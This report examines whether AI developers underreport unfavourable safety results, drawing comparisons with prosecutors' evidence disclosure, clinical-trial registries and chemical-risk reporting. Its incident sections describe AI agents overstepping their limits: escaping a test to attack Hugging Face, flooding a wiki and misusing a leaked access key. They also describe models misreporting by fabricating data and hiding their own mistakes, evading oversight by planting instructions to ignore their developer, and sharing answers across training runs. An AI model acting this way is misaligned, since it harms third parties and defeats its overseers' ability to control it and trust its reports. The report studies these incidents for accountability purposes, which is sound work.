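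The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. The standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four points to its score, and in some cases six, without being noticed. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave slightly higher figures than Epoch did. The seven were 1.1 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. Epoch also looked at only one model per developer, on one benchmark.

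More importantly, GPQA measures an ability developers want their models to have. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is usually more convenient for the developer, and outsiders often can't rerun the test because the questions are private. So Epoch's result is good evidence that developers don't invent scores others can check, but weaker evidence about the scores that matter most for safety.

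### Choosing how to test

A developer can also mislead people with true numbers. On the website Chatbot Arena, volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

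Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score would then be about 20 points too high on average, even though nobody had falsified anything. If some versions really were better, part of the best version's lead would be real. The site's operators replied that the practice was not unfair because any developer could submit more versions. That addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, but publishing only the best score can still mislead readers who don't know how many others the developer discarded.

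On dangerous-capability tests, developers can get a reassuring score by testing the model badly. Testers use the word "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to do its best, for example by giving it the right tools and several attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected examples of poor elicitation in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*:

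- Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.
- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model on some AI research tasks. METR, an independent testing organisation, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable.

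Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is. He also says that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its test could not support it.

The number of attempts matters because people who use a model can try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave the model only one attempt on its AI research tasks.

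The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in which it had to pick one correct answer to each question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. This suggests that o3 was no more dangerous. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, point out that the test's creators later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A careful reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have got the wrong impression. This doesn't look like concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and the creators published their recommended method only after its report.

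All of these cases could have happened without bad intent. A tester has every reason to check an alarming score for mistakes but may accept a reassuring one without checking. This is the confirmation bias that Burke described in prosecutors.

### Results without reasons

Reed and her or his colleagues' main aim was to find out how much developers explain.

One study checked the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a list of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. At least two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

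OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or had published too little to compare.

The companies often left out different things, so they could improve by copying one another. Google DeepMind, unlike the other two, gave margins of error for its virology test, but it left out human experts' scores and compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The original chart showed that Gemini had improved, but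 not that it had reached the level of an expert.

All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of them gave example questions, fully described their elicitation, or specified what result would have shown their conclusions to be wrong. The last omission is probably the most serious, because a developer that never names a failing score can treat almost any score as a pass.

Stein-Perlman makes the same criticism of the companies' reasoning. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that scores on the fourth were approaching the maximum. The company did not explain why these results put o3 just below the danger line rather than just above it. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what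 those thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

One of his examples resembles undisclosed impeachment evidence. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered a particular biology test valid for ruling out danger, because scores were already so high. In the Claude 4 report it used the test again and stated that its models were below the threshold, without repeating the warning. Someone who read only the Claude 4 report would have had no reason to doubt the result, although the warning was available in the earlier report.

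Both critiques concern 2025 reports, and later reports may explain more. The critiques also show that developers publish many unfavourable results. For example, critics could question OpenAI's conclusion about o3 only because OpenAI had published the high scores.

### Assessments that never appeared

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The company committed to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier requires different protections.

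The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following this framework. The allegation covers a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three model reports mentions the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

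OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and the new one explains how this work meets particular legal requirements. OpenAI did assess the models under the older framework and published Astra's Critical rating, so it was not hiding its most alarming hacking result.

According to the Midas Project, the weakness in this answer is that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Two months before the Astra release, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, so readers needed a conclusion about loss of control more than any other.

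OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, perhaps in the confidential report that the EU Code requires. Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept an assessment private or never made it. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, the dispute would be about whether its published summaries were complete enough.

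The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February, as Fortune (2026) reported. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the framework required the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, and should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The dispute was mainly about safeguards, but it also shows how hard it is to hold a company to a promise that it wrote and interprets itself.

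There are complaints about other developers too. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two:

- **Google.** For seven days, users appear to have had access to an unannounced model while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous one.
- **xAI.** The company published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

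If the account is right, Google reported late. The xAI case looks more like a broken promise than a hidden result, since the score is public. Publishing a bad result does little good if the company can then decide that its own rule doesn't apply.

### Incidents on other people's websites

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly that month.

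If that account is accurate, poor monitoring caused the delay, not concealment. California alleges that OpenAI also "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a warning is very different from missing one, and the state has not yet had to prove either.

Another incident is harder to excuse this way, because OpenAI knew about it. In May, its agents began writing on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers noticed the activity and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They found about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

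It is less clear who knew about the incident and when. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the incident hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew even before the attack on Hugging Face, because visits from OpenAI's internet addresses came just before the agents stopped posting. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. Both accounts could be right if staff found the posts early and senior leaders heard about them later. In criminal law, such a gap would make no difference because courts treat a prosecutor's office as one entity.

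OpenAI said it had seen the wiki posts as "misalignment", meaning behaviour that doesn't follow human values and safety goals, and as similar to examples it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, for which companies have established procedures. It said neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

The Next Web partly accepts this. The EU Code, which OpenAI signed, does set deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly count as either, so OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident. It was still important evidence, because the agents had been doing ordinary web searches and nobody had asked them to hack anything. Mowshowitz says OpenAI also left the episode out of what METR and Redwood, another outside research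 group, might have investigated. He concludes that the law should require disclosure of such behaviour instead of leaving the decision to developers.

### What developers have disclosed voluntarily

On 16 September, twelve days after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI released its promised rules for reporting misalignment, along with six new reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describe them:

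- A model related to Astra added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use. Some told it to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for companies' earnings figures searched public code for leaked access keys and used one that it found. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
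- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store to exchange questions and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

All six of these unfavourable results involved unreleased models or training runs, so outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of them. OpenAI also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company trying only to protect its reputation would probably not have published this.

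The reports were not especially prompt, however. The earliest event took place in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI reported it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six events as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. Both could be true if staff discovered the October event much later, but that would again suggest that monitoring was slow.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. They then choose one of three tracks:

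| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed deadline announced |

An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree. OpenAI also says it will favour disclosure when it isn't sure how significant an incident is. Justice Marshall wanted prosecutors to follow a similar rule.

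But the fixed deadlines may not apply to the worst cases. OpenAI expects complex incidents that involve other organisations to go on the slowest track. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have gone on that track, and the wiki incident might have too. Delay can be sensible, for example to give a victim time to fix a security flaw, and OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But the rules are voluntary, and the final appeal is to leaders who would bear much of the harm from disclosure.

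OpenAI has also disclosed that it paused some of its work on Astra and that safety problems led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Other developers have reported findings against their own interest. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, and Google DeepMind replaced its low AI research score with a much higher one. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly.

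### More than 80 losses of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, his office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows of.

Bonta had announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office says OpenAI has responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

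OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated.

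The figure of 80 suggests that the public had heard about only some of what OpenAI knew, but we can't infer from it how many incidents the company concealed. OpenAI had already made some incidents public, and the complaint's opening account doesn't list all 80 or define "lost control". Some may have been trivial, and many may have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong. It therefore won't decide whether the Midas Project is right about the missing risk tiers. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI did stonewall investigators, it is hard to believe it made its public statements about transparency in good faith. The case may still reveal more about the 80 incidents, because each side in an American civil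 lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

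## How likely is underreporting by AI developers?

Underreporting a result means omitting, delaying or softening it, or never recording it. How often developers do this depends mainly on whether outsiders can check the result. Large developers probably underreport fewer than 10% of the unfavourable results covered by a law or public promise when anyone can rerun the test. They probably underreport 10% to 30% when the model is public but the test needs special access, and 30% to 60% when they have not released the model.

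Nobody has measured these rates. There is some direct evidence about tests that anyone can rerun, but the estimate for unreleased models is mostly inferred from how drug and chemical companies have behaved.

### Why silence can give a company away

In theory, companies might publish bad results even if no law required it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will disclose it even when it is poor, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

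Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students' grades. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 tell employers their grade. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would therefore do better to disclose their grades. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 discloses too. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades have nothing to gain by disclosing them. Economists call this process "unravelling".

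The argument assumes that outsiders know the developer has a result. If the argument held for AI, customers and regulators would assume the worst about any developer that said nothing about its biology tests, and all developers except those with the worst results would publish.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business itself. In his explanation, a manager may have no information and no way to prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

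A simple example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a company has run the test with probability q. It can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't fake one. Outsiders judge every silent company by the average score for all silent companies, so a company publishes any score above that average, t, and withholds any below it.

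The silent companies are a mixture:

- A share 1 − q of all companies never ran the test. Their models would score 0.5 on average.
- A share q × t ran the test and scored below t. Their average is t ÷ 2.

A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so t must equal the average for the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + (q × t) × (t ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + (q × t)]

Solving for t gives:

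t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

| Chance that a company has a result (q) | Share of results withheld (t) | Share of all companies hiding a result | Chance that a silent company is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 9% | 90% |

The share of companies hiding a result hardly changes between the first two rows because, as testing becomes more common, companies withhold a smaller share of their results but have more results to withhold. When 90% of companies test, outsiders know that about two-thirds of silent companies are hiding a poor score, but they can't tell which ones. Silence hurts companies enough to make them disclose most bad results only when outsiders are almost certain that they ran the test.

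The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers is a real example of this uncertainty.

Smith also describes models in which disclosure itself has a downside for the company. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosing hurt a company as much as a 0.1 drop in its score, companies would withhold every score below 0.2, even if everyone knew they had run the test. Disclosure has such downsides for AI developers, because the details of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, or help a competitor.

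All of these models describe voluntary disclosure. A legal duty adds a possible penalty for silence, which should lead companies to disclose more bad results. But the models also assume that companies' disclosures are accurate, and they ignore companies' freedom to choose an easy test or describe a result vaguely. In the other direction, they seem to underestimate how often managers disclose bad news. Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that managers forecast bad news about earnings more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

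### How far developers resemble prosecutors

Outside scrutiny is a reason to expect AI developers to do better than English prosecutors, who were still withholding some evidence favourable to the defence in roughly 1% to 5% of contested cases when inspectors last checked. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, whereas a defendant can't rerun the police investigation. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and researchers, journalists and competitors examine each release closely, which doesn't happen with most criminal cases once they are over.

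Other differences give developers more reason to underreport than prosecutors have. A prosecutor who discloses a witness statement may lose one case, while a developer that reports a serious problem may have to delay its main product as competitors release theirs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition encourages AI companies to put capabilities ahead of thorough safety work, and that outsiders often can't check the companies' safety claims because so much of the work is secret. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that a developer that admits a problem also suffers most of the harm from doing so, such as bad publicity, while everyone in the field can learn from the admission.

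Developers also have no opposing lawyer looking for what they left out, and no trial that might expose it. English prosecutors corrected most of their early mistakes at the second review, but an AI developer usually has nothing to prompt a second look. Developers may therefore be more comparable to prosecutors making their first decisions, when prosecutors wrongly held back favourable evidence in 8% of files in one inspection and 19% in another.

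Even those figures can't be applied directly to AI developers. They count case files, many of which may have contained no evidence favourable to the defence. If so, prosecutors failed in a larger share of the cases where they had such evidence to disclose. The estimates for AI developers concern only unfavourable results, which developers always have a reason to withhold.

### Missing drug trials

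Companies that must report on their own products are a closer match for AI developers than prosecutors are. A 2007 American law requires organisations that run certain clinical trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine them more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results.

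DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. The organisations running the trials had reported results for 41% on time and 23% late, and had reported none for the remaining 36%. Compliance had stopped improving the previous year, and the researchers saw no sign that the regulator had enforced the reporting requirement.

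FDA (2026) still found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers, and the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about it. The comparable earlier figure was 36%, but the FDA used its own method, so the difference may not be a real improvement. According to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*, some recipients seem to have done nothing wrong, because their trials had valid permission to delay or their results were still under review.

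Disorganisation may explain much of this. The U.S. government reported only 31% of its own trials on time, the lowest share of any kind of sponsor, though it had no product to protect. After allowing for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside government. Experience mattered even more. The odds of ever reporting were about 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. This is encouraging for AI, because most leading developers are large companies that publish such reports regularly.

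But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as we would expect if companies published most results on time and deliberately held back a few. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, says companies are suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether the missing results were worse than the published ones, so their study can't show whether he is right. RAPS's *Study most sponsors complete postmarketing trials publish results* describes a smaller study of trials that regulators required for medicines already on sale. Sponsors had published 94% of the trials of how well a medicine worked but only 75% of the safety studies.

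The registry also tests the unravelling argument. It lists each trial, so outsiders know that a result should exist, and a missing one should look bad. More than a third of the trials still had no results. Presumably hardly anyone noticed, since half of the trials had 57 participants or fewer. The argument depends on outsiders' attention as well as their knowledge, and a new model from a leading developer gets far more attention than a small drug trial.

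DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because a registry showed which trials had taken place. AI has no comparable registry of tests, so nobody outside a developer could count the results missing from its safety testing.

### An amnesty for chemical companies

Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The company must first decide whether a finding is serious enough to report, as an AI developer must under California's incident rules.

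The EPA came to suspect that companies often failed to report findings they should have. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency complained that some were "wrongly discounting" serious findings. A company might find tumours in laboratory animals, weigh this against its other evidence, conclude that the chemical was probably safe and report nothing. The EPA wanted the finding at once and would weigh the evidence itself. It also rejected the excuse that a chemical was still in development and nobody had been exposed to it. An AI developer could make the same excuse about a model that has no customers yet.

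The agency then offered an amnesty. Companies that searched their files and handed over old studies would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to $1 million per company. They would face no further civil penalty for reporting those studies late.

By 1996 the EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. *Unreasonable Risk* (Cuadros, Green and colleagues, 1998) puts the number of studies submitted under the amnesty at more than 10,000. From 1977 to December 2025, the EPA received 25,222 substantial-risk notices, including those from the amnesty. If each study counted as one notice, roughly 40% of all the notices came from the amnesty.

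The 10,000 figure calls for some caution because it comes from the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative organisation that was very critical of the chemical industry, not from the EPA. The amnesty's terms also encouraged companies to submit doubtful cases. A company with only animal studies reached the $1 million limit at its 167th, and could then submit more at no extra charge to protect itself from later penalties. Many of the 10,000 may therefore have been borderline. Even so, the amnesty shows that companies can fail to report thousands of findings for up to 14 years without the regulator knowing how many are missing.

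It also did not end the problem. In 2006 and 2007 DuPont gave the EPA 176 rat inhalation studies, and the agency decided that 57 of them met the reporting standard (according to AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of the case record). The EPA has had trouble keeping up with the reports companies do send. When its staff cleared a backlog of about 3,000 risk reports, they marked 920 as high interest.

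Companies seem to report more accurately when the rule leaves less to their judgement. Large polluters must report their releases of each listed chemical if they handle more than a fixed amount of it. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) cites an EPA check of selected industries, which found that facilities correctly reported 88% of the chemicals above the threshold. But they still tended to understate how much they released into the air or sent elsewhere, sometimes by as much as half.

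### Four ways to keep a risk out of sight

Withholding a finished study is one of several ways to keep a risk from the public. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that AI companies might also use.

| Practice | What it involves | What it could look like in AI |
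|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influencing what research takes place and how | Giving a model one attempt at a dangerous task when real users could make many |
| Information visibility | Controlling who sees the findings, inside and outside the company | Keeping an incident from the public, or from the people writing the model report |
| Perceived credibility | Shaping how far people trust the evidence | Publishing a reassuring score without an earlier warning that the test no longer works |
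| Information acknowledgment | Avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk | Treating a new kind of misbehaviour as more of the same |

Developers have done things that resemble most of these examples, though often with no sign of bad intent. The law can also address some of these practices more easily than others. An investigator or employee might reveal a hidden finding, but a company that never runs a test has not underreported anything unless a rule or promise required that test.

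Wagner explains that a manufacturer is often better off not knowing whether its product is harmful, unless a specific, enforceable rule requires the research. Research into harms can give injured customers evidence for a lawsuit, while good results are worth little unless the company publishes them, and then competitors can use them for free. Makers of tobacco and breast implants resisted safety research for years.

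However, a company can also hurt itself by not testing its product. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on its drug Bendectin before selling it, and lost early lawsuits from people who blamed the drug for birth defects. Later research found that it caused them extremely rarely, if at all, so proper tests might have protected the company. An AI developer that skips a test runs a similar risk, since it will have no evidence to offer if someone later blames its model for an attack.

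Companies can also fail to acknowledge a problem that is already public. After a series of incidents with its chatbot Bing Chat in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). None of the AI laws discussed here was in force then, so this was not underreporting in this report's sense, but it left researchers without an official account to learn from.

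### Why developers might report well

The best argument for optimism is that developers, especially OpenAI, have already published a lot of damaging information, some of it about unreleased models. Few prosecutors have volunteered anything comparable.

Developers also have good reasons to keep disclosing bad results. A prosecutor may never face the same defendant again, but a developer publishes a new model report every few months for many of the same readers. Readers who catch it hiding one bad result will doubt its later reports. Hundreds of employees may know about a serious incident, and some have legal protection if they report it.

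Developers have made promises to governments too. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic promised to notify the U.S. government if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. Google DeepMind said it "aims to share information" with the authorities about models that pose a serious risk it has not controlled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a system for developers to share information about risks. Its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) says reporting rules should be "precisely scoped". That would make the rules easier to follow, but narrow rules would also let developers leave more out.

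These points make it unlikely that a leading developer would hide a clear catastrophic danger in a model it was about to sell, but they are less reassuring about smaller or more ambiguous findings. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and many employees, yet it treated the German wiki posts as another example of a known problem and kept quiet until outsiders published them. Chemical companies made a similar judgement about tumours in laboratory animals.

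### Estimates for each type of result

The percentages below are judgements about large developers over the next year or two, assuming the rules stay roughly as they are. They apply only to results that a law or public promise covers.

| Type of result | Example | Likely share underreported | Confidence | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can rerun the test | A released model's score on a public honesty test | Under 10% | Fairly high | A true score with a misleading comparison |
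| Released model, but the test needs special access | A biology test with secret questions and the safeguards off | 10–30% | Moderate | Weak testing or a missing caveat |
| Unreleased model | Deception during training or internal use | 30–60% | Low | Delay, or no record at all |

**Tests that outsiders can rerun.** Epoch AI's comparison found no clear exaggeration by any of the seven developers that had reported their own scores. But seven is a small sample. Even if 35% of developers exaggerated noticeably, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among seven. The comparison also used a test on which developers want high scores. The estimate therefore relies partly on reasoning about incentives. A false score on a public test gains a company little, and anyone can expose it, so a developer is more likely to publish the right number and make it look better than it is.

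**Released models that need special access.** Outsiders know that the model exists and that the developer should have tested it for dangerous abilities, so they would notice if the developer reported nothing. They can't easily tell whether the developer tested it well or mentioned every reason for doubt, and even the most detailed reports of 2025 left important gaps. The range is close to the failure rates in comparable fields, from the 12% of chemicals that polluters did not correctly report to the 30% of drug trials with no reported results. Large, experienced developers should be nearer the bottom of the range. The range could be too low if weak testing is common, because nobody counts the results that better tests would have revealed.

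Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, let alone that it failed a test. Developers also have more room to decide that a finding about such a model is too minor or too similar to earlier ones to report. The drug trials suggest a range for how often results go unreported or are reported late. About 30% of trials had no results in the FDA's recent count, and 59% had late or missing results in the earlier study. AI developers attract more attention than most organisations that run trials, but only for the models that people know about. OpenAI took eleven months to report one of its six incidents, which suggests that delay will be common even at a company that has promised to be open.

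Probably no law or promise covers most unfavourable results on unreleased models, so the public will hear about an even smaller share of them than the table implies. Outsiders may soon be able to measure underreporting directly. If California's lawsuit produces a full list of OpenAI's alleged losses of control, they could check which ones a duty or promise covered and how many of those OpenAI reported on time.

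## Does opening the whole file work?

Opening prosecutors' files gives defence lawyers much more evidence, and earlier. Favourable evidence may still not help the defendant, because the police may leave it out of the file or the defence may never read it. In four Texas counties, defence lawyers opened none of the electronic evidence in 4% to 27% of felony cases. AI developers could open their own files by registering every test they run and letting qualified outsiders read the raw results, but someone would have to pay those outsiders.

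### Taking the choice away from the prosecutor

Lawyers call the exchange of evidence before trial "discovery". Under the Brady rule, evidence that helps the defendant normally reaches the defence only if someone on the prosecution side recognises that it is helpful and important. In open-file discovery, the prosecutor hands over nearly everything in the file, whichever side it helps, and the defence decides what is useful. Prosecutors can still keep back their own legal notes and ask a judge to let them withhold anything that would endanger a witness.

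Turner and Redlich (2016), in *Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases*, identified 17 states with rules of this kind, which normally cover witnesses' names, their statements and police reports. Another 23 states required prosecutors to disclose only some of these.

North Carolina adopted open files in 2004, after the exoneration of Alan Gell, who had been convicted of murder partly because the prosecution withheld evidence. In felony cases, the defence can ask for the complete files of every police force, investigating agency and prosecutor's office involved.

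Texas followed with the Michael Morton Act, which took effect in January 2014. Morton spent almost 25 years in prison for his wife's murder after the prosecutor hid evidence of his innocence. In 2011, DNA on a bandanna found near the couple's home cleared him and pointed to another man, whom a jury later convicted. Before the act, according to Texas Appleseed and Texas Defender Service's *Towards More Transparent Justice* (2015), Texas defendants had no right to see the state's evidence without a court order, and courts could not order prosecutors to hand over police offence reports.

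The Act requires prosecutors to provide almost all relevant material "as soon as practicable" after the defence asks for it. Prosecutors must disclose favourable information even without a request, and even after a conviction. Before any plea or trial, both sides must also certify a list of what the prosecution has disclosed. The list makes it much easier to settle an argument ten years later about whether a document was in the file.

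Some prosecutors did not comply at first. Texas Appleseed and Texas Defender Service reviewed offices' written policies from the law's first year and surveyed defence lawyers. Some offices withheld whole categories of documents, such as medical records. Others waited for a formal charge before disclosing anything, or asked defendants to give up their right to discovery in exchange for a better plea deal. The two groups still advised against changing the law again so soon, because they expected practice to improve.

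### The DNA report in the Duke lacrosse case

In March 2006 a woman who had danced at a party held by Duke University's lacrosse team told the police that three men had raped her there. Mike Nifong, the district attorney in Durham, North Carolina, was running for election and took over the case himself. The state laboratory found no semen, blood or saliva in the samples from her medical examination, so Nifong's office sent them to a private laboratory for more sensitive tests.

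According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Amended Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order of Discipline*, the private laboratory found DNA from up to four men, none of them on the team, on several of the items. The laboratory's director, Brian Meehan, told Nifong this in April. In May, Meehan gave him a ten-page report covering only three pieces of evidence, all with DNA consistent with a known person's. Two were false fingernails that might have carried DNA from two players. The third was a swab with DNA consistent with the woman's boyfriend's. The report left out the DNA from the unidentified men and did not say that the tests had excluded the whole team as its source.

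Nifong gave this report to the defence. Three days later he obtained charges against a third player. The player lived in the house, and his DNA might have been on a fingernail found in his own rubbish bin. When a judge asked about disclosure, Nifong answered, "I've turned over everything I have."

The defence kept asking for the laboratory's complete file, and in September a judge ordered Nifong to provide it. He handed over 1,844 pages of underlying data in October. Brad Bannon, a lawyer for the third player, had known nothing about DNA analysis. As Bannon (2025), in *The DIY of DNA*, recalls, he learned enough in six weeks to cross-examine Meehan about it in court. The defence team needed between 60 and 100 hours with the data to establish what the report had omitted. In April 2007 the state's attorney general dismissed the charges and declared all three players innocent. (Nifong lost his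 licence to practise law.)

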